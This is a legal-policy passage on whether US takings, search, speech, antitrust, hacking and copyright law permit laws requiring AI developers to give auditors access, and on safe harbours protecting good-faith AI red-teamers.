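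Massachusetts required cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if that might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down. The companies had worked hard to protect their recipes, and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value as secrets. The lead opinion also rejected the argument that permission to keep selling cigarettes in Massachusetts was a fair exchange for disclosing them.

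An audit law would be easier to defend than the Massachusetts law, because an auditor who reads a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement doesn't destroy it. Developers would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. But the Court distinguished Monsanto's case because pesticides are hazardous and the company's data concerned those hazards. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is closer to a hazardous product like a pesticide or an ordinary one like raisins. The pesticide comparison is convincing for an audit of whether a model helps people build weapons, but much less so for a general demand to see how the developer trained it.

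A recent case over drug prices also favours access. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug makers to report their costs, profits and reasons when they raise the price of an expensive drug by 10% or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's argument that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. The judges treated publication as a regulation, to be weighed by its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, rather than as an automatic taking, like a seizure of land. A company whose secret Oregon published might still have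 a claim.

The Supreme Court may reopen the question. In its petition, the industry's trade group PhRMA (2026) asks whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lose any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets are protected. In June the Court asked for the federal government's view on whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), who works for a group that litigates for business interests, writes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions a term. He reads the request as a sign that the Court is interested.

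A developer's claim depends on timing as well as confidentiality. A developer that trains a model after an access law passes knows the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978, but one that finished its model earlier can argue that the rules changed after it invested. Illinois announced its audits about 18 months before they start and lets developers bind auditors to confidentiality, so its Act looks fairly safe from such claims. Even a successful claim might not stop an audit, because the Court in *Monsanto* held that the company should seek compensation rather than an order blocking the law. That compensation would probably be small if the trade secret stayed confidential.

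### Auditors on the premises

Requiring companies to allow physical entry carries more legal risk. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to speak to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was an automatic taking, however little the visits cost the farms, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter. OpenAI could make the same argument against a law that let a private evaluator work in its offices.

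The Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections. The government can require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration if the access relates to the risk and is roughly proportionate to it. American AI developers don't need permission of this kind to release a model, so Congress would first have to create a licence or registration for the largest models and make audits a condition of it. Auditing through a remote interface would avoid most of the problem because nobody enters the building. The *Stolfi* judges also refused to treat trade secrets like land, which supports treating remote access more leniently.

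### Review before compliance

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and a court could treat an auditor acting under a legal mandate as the government's agent. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotel owners to show their guest registers to the police on demand or risk arrest on the spot. The Court ruled against the city because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied.

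The Court required little of the police. They could issue a simple written demand without showing probable cause, and an owner who objected could take it to a judge or an administrative official. If officers feared that the owner would alter the register before then, they could guard it. Businesses in "closely regulated" industries get less protection, but the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. An AI law should not rely on courts treating AI as a fifth.

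The technical arbitrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose could conduct this review if the arbitrator is independent and the developer faces no penalty for refusing access before the decision. An order to preserve the logs and the model version during the dispute would be the equivalent of guarding the register. A ruling within two or three days could satisfy *Patel*, though the developer would have to get a real hearing in that time.

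### Access and forced speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on political controversies. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online companies assess in writing how their services might harm children, even though the state had promised to keep the assessments confidential.

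Letting an auditor run tests is different because the developer doesn't have to express an opinion. The developer opens a connection or hands over a log, and the auditor writes the report. A court could still treat producing documents as speech, but *Stolfi* would help the auditor even then. The judges classed the drug reports Oregon requires as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* concludes that, in the Ninth Circuit, required reports to the government now face the strictest test only if they force a political or ideological statement.

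One *Stolfi* judge, Carlos Bea, dissented on speech because the law made companies explain their pricing strategy. But even he accepted the duties to report plain facts such as prices and revenue. An access law would be safest if it asked for existing records, test results and the ability to query the model, and didn't require the developer to write essays about the harm its products might do. Audits of how a model handles political topics would be more exposed than audits of its ability to help hackers, because a demand for the developer's rules on political answers looks much like the demand in *X Corp.*

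The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction between parts of California's climate laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### The xAI case

The most relevant pending case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial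 speech because customers could use them to choose a model, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its First Amendment claim once both sides had produced evidence.

xAI also called the law a taking. Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, as PPC Land (2026) reports. An AI developer that resisted an audit on the same grounds would have to be more specific.

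xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question about a list that the statute leaves open. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act as well, in April, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes.

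Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other disclosure laws. Such a ruling would threaten auditor access less than publication requirements. Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly from laws that make it report to the government, and only the first kind normally faces the strictest test. If xAI wins, for example, Illinois's requirement that developers publish frameworks and audit summaries would be in more danger than its access clause. Legislators can prepare by putting access and publication in separate sections and stating that each survives if a court strikes down the other.

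### Why antitrust law supplies little

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist can usually choose whom to deal with, which makes it harder for auditors to use antitrust law against a dominant developer that refuses them access. Telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a rival's customer complained that Verizon had deliberately filled the rivals' orders badly. The Court found no antitrust violation, partly because regulators were already dealing with the problem. *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal* (Abrams, 2025) quotes Justice Scalia's statement that, where such regulation exists, the extra benefit of antitrust "will tend to be small". By that reasoning, an AI access law could make antitrust claims even weaker.

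The main exception covers a dominant company that ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. Particle Health, a start-up that retrieves patients' records for other companies, argues that its dispute with Epic falls within this exception. Abrams estimates that Epic has roughly 60% of the market for large hospitals' record systems. Epic cut off several of Particle's customers in April 2024, and Particle sued that September, claiming that Epic wanted to take over the market for supplying records to health insurers. Epic says it was protecting patients' privacy.

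In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald let Particle's monopolisation claims against Epic go ahead, along with a claim of interference with contracts (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit*, 2025). She thought Particle had described conduct that could suggest Epic had acted against its own economic interest (MLex, *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed*, 2025). Epic pointed out that she had dismissed most of the claims and had found the corrective plan that a records network imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*). No later ruling appears to be public, and Particle's remaining claims are still unproven more than two years after it sued. Texas filed its own monopoly suit against Epic in December 2025 (Landi, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges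 Epic monopolizes EHR market*, 2025).

Other companies have found the exception narrow. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Apple's decision to stop sharing certain heart-rate data with the app maker AliveCor was a refusal to deal (Network Law Review), which antitrust law normally permits. Unlike Particle and AliveCor, a nonprofit auditor doesn't compete with the company it would sue, so antitrust law would help it no more than the unfair-competition claim that Real Time used against PointClickCare.

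### Testing without an invitation

An uninvited auditor usually has only an ordinary account, and several laws affect what she can do with it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. Although he had misused the database, he was entitled to enter it, and the Act covers only people who reach files or areas that are off limits to them.

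The *Van Buren* ruling makes it much less likely that an auditor commits a crime by asking a chatbot questions that its terms forbid. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, and the ruling doesn't affect contract claims. After *Van Buren*, an appeals court again sided with the analytics company hiQ on whether scraping public LinkedIn profiles was likely to break the federal hacking law, but hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's contract terms and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

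Uninvited testers also risk violating federal copyright law, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024, on the Copyright Office's advice, it refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The office took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. That finding was probably correct, but the refusal left the researchers with no remedy. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

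X Corp. sued two nonprofits over the scraping of posts for research on hate speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. On appeal, one judge questioned the damages X claimed, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. But a small research group might not survive years of litigation, even if it wins.

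### Safe harbours and what a duty could add

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them an independent way to appeal. The technical protection matters because automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher testing for dangerous answers from someone who wants them. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned an artist who was showing that its model reproduced film stills.

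After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its promise for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. These protections depend on a company's consent, as does the promise not to retaliate in the EU's code of practice. No American legislature appears to have passed a general safe harbour for AI testing.

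A duty not to block access could cover retaliation as well as refusals, since an account ban ends a test just as effectively.

| Threat to the tester | Protection now | What a duty could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking charge | *Van Buren*; a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security research | A statement that good-faith testing through an ordinary account is authorised |
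| Suit for breaking the terms | Voluntary promises | No enforcement of terms that ban good-faith testing or publication |
| Claim for bypassing a technical lock | An exemption for security research, but not for AI trustworthiness research generally | A permanent exemption, which only Congress can enact |
| Account ban | Voluntary promises and appeals | Written reasons, a fast appeal and restored access |

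Congress has already limited contract terms in a similar way with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews. A ban on lawsuits against testers would be harder to defend, because the First Amendment also protects the right to go to court. It would be safer to give testers a defence and make a developer that sues and loses pay the testers' legal costs.

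Testers should lose the protection if they take other users' data, attack a live system or publish working instructions for a weapon. A developer should also be able to suspend an account immediately if it sees signs of real danger, so long as it explains why and someone independent reviews the decision within a few days. Letting testers register beforehand would prevent many mistaken bans, but registration should be optional so that developers can't always tell which accounts belong to auditors.
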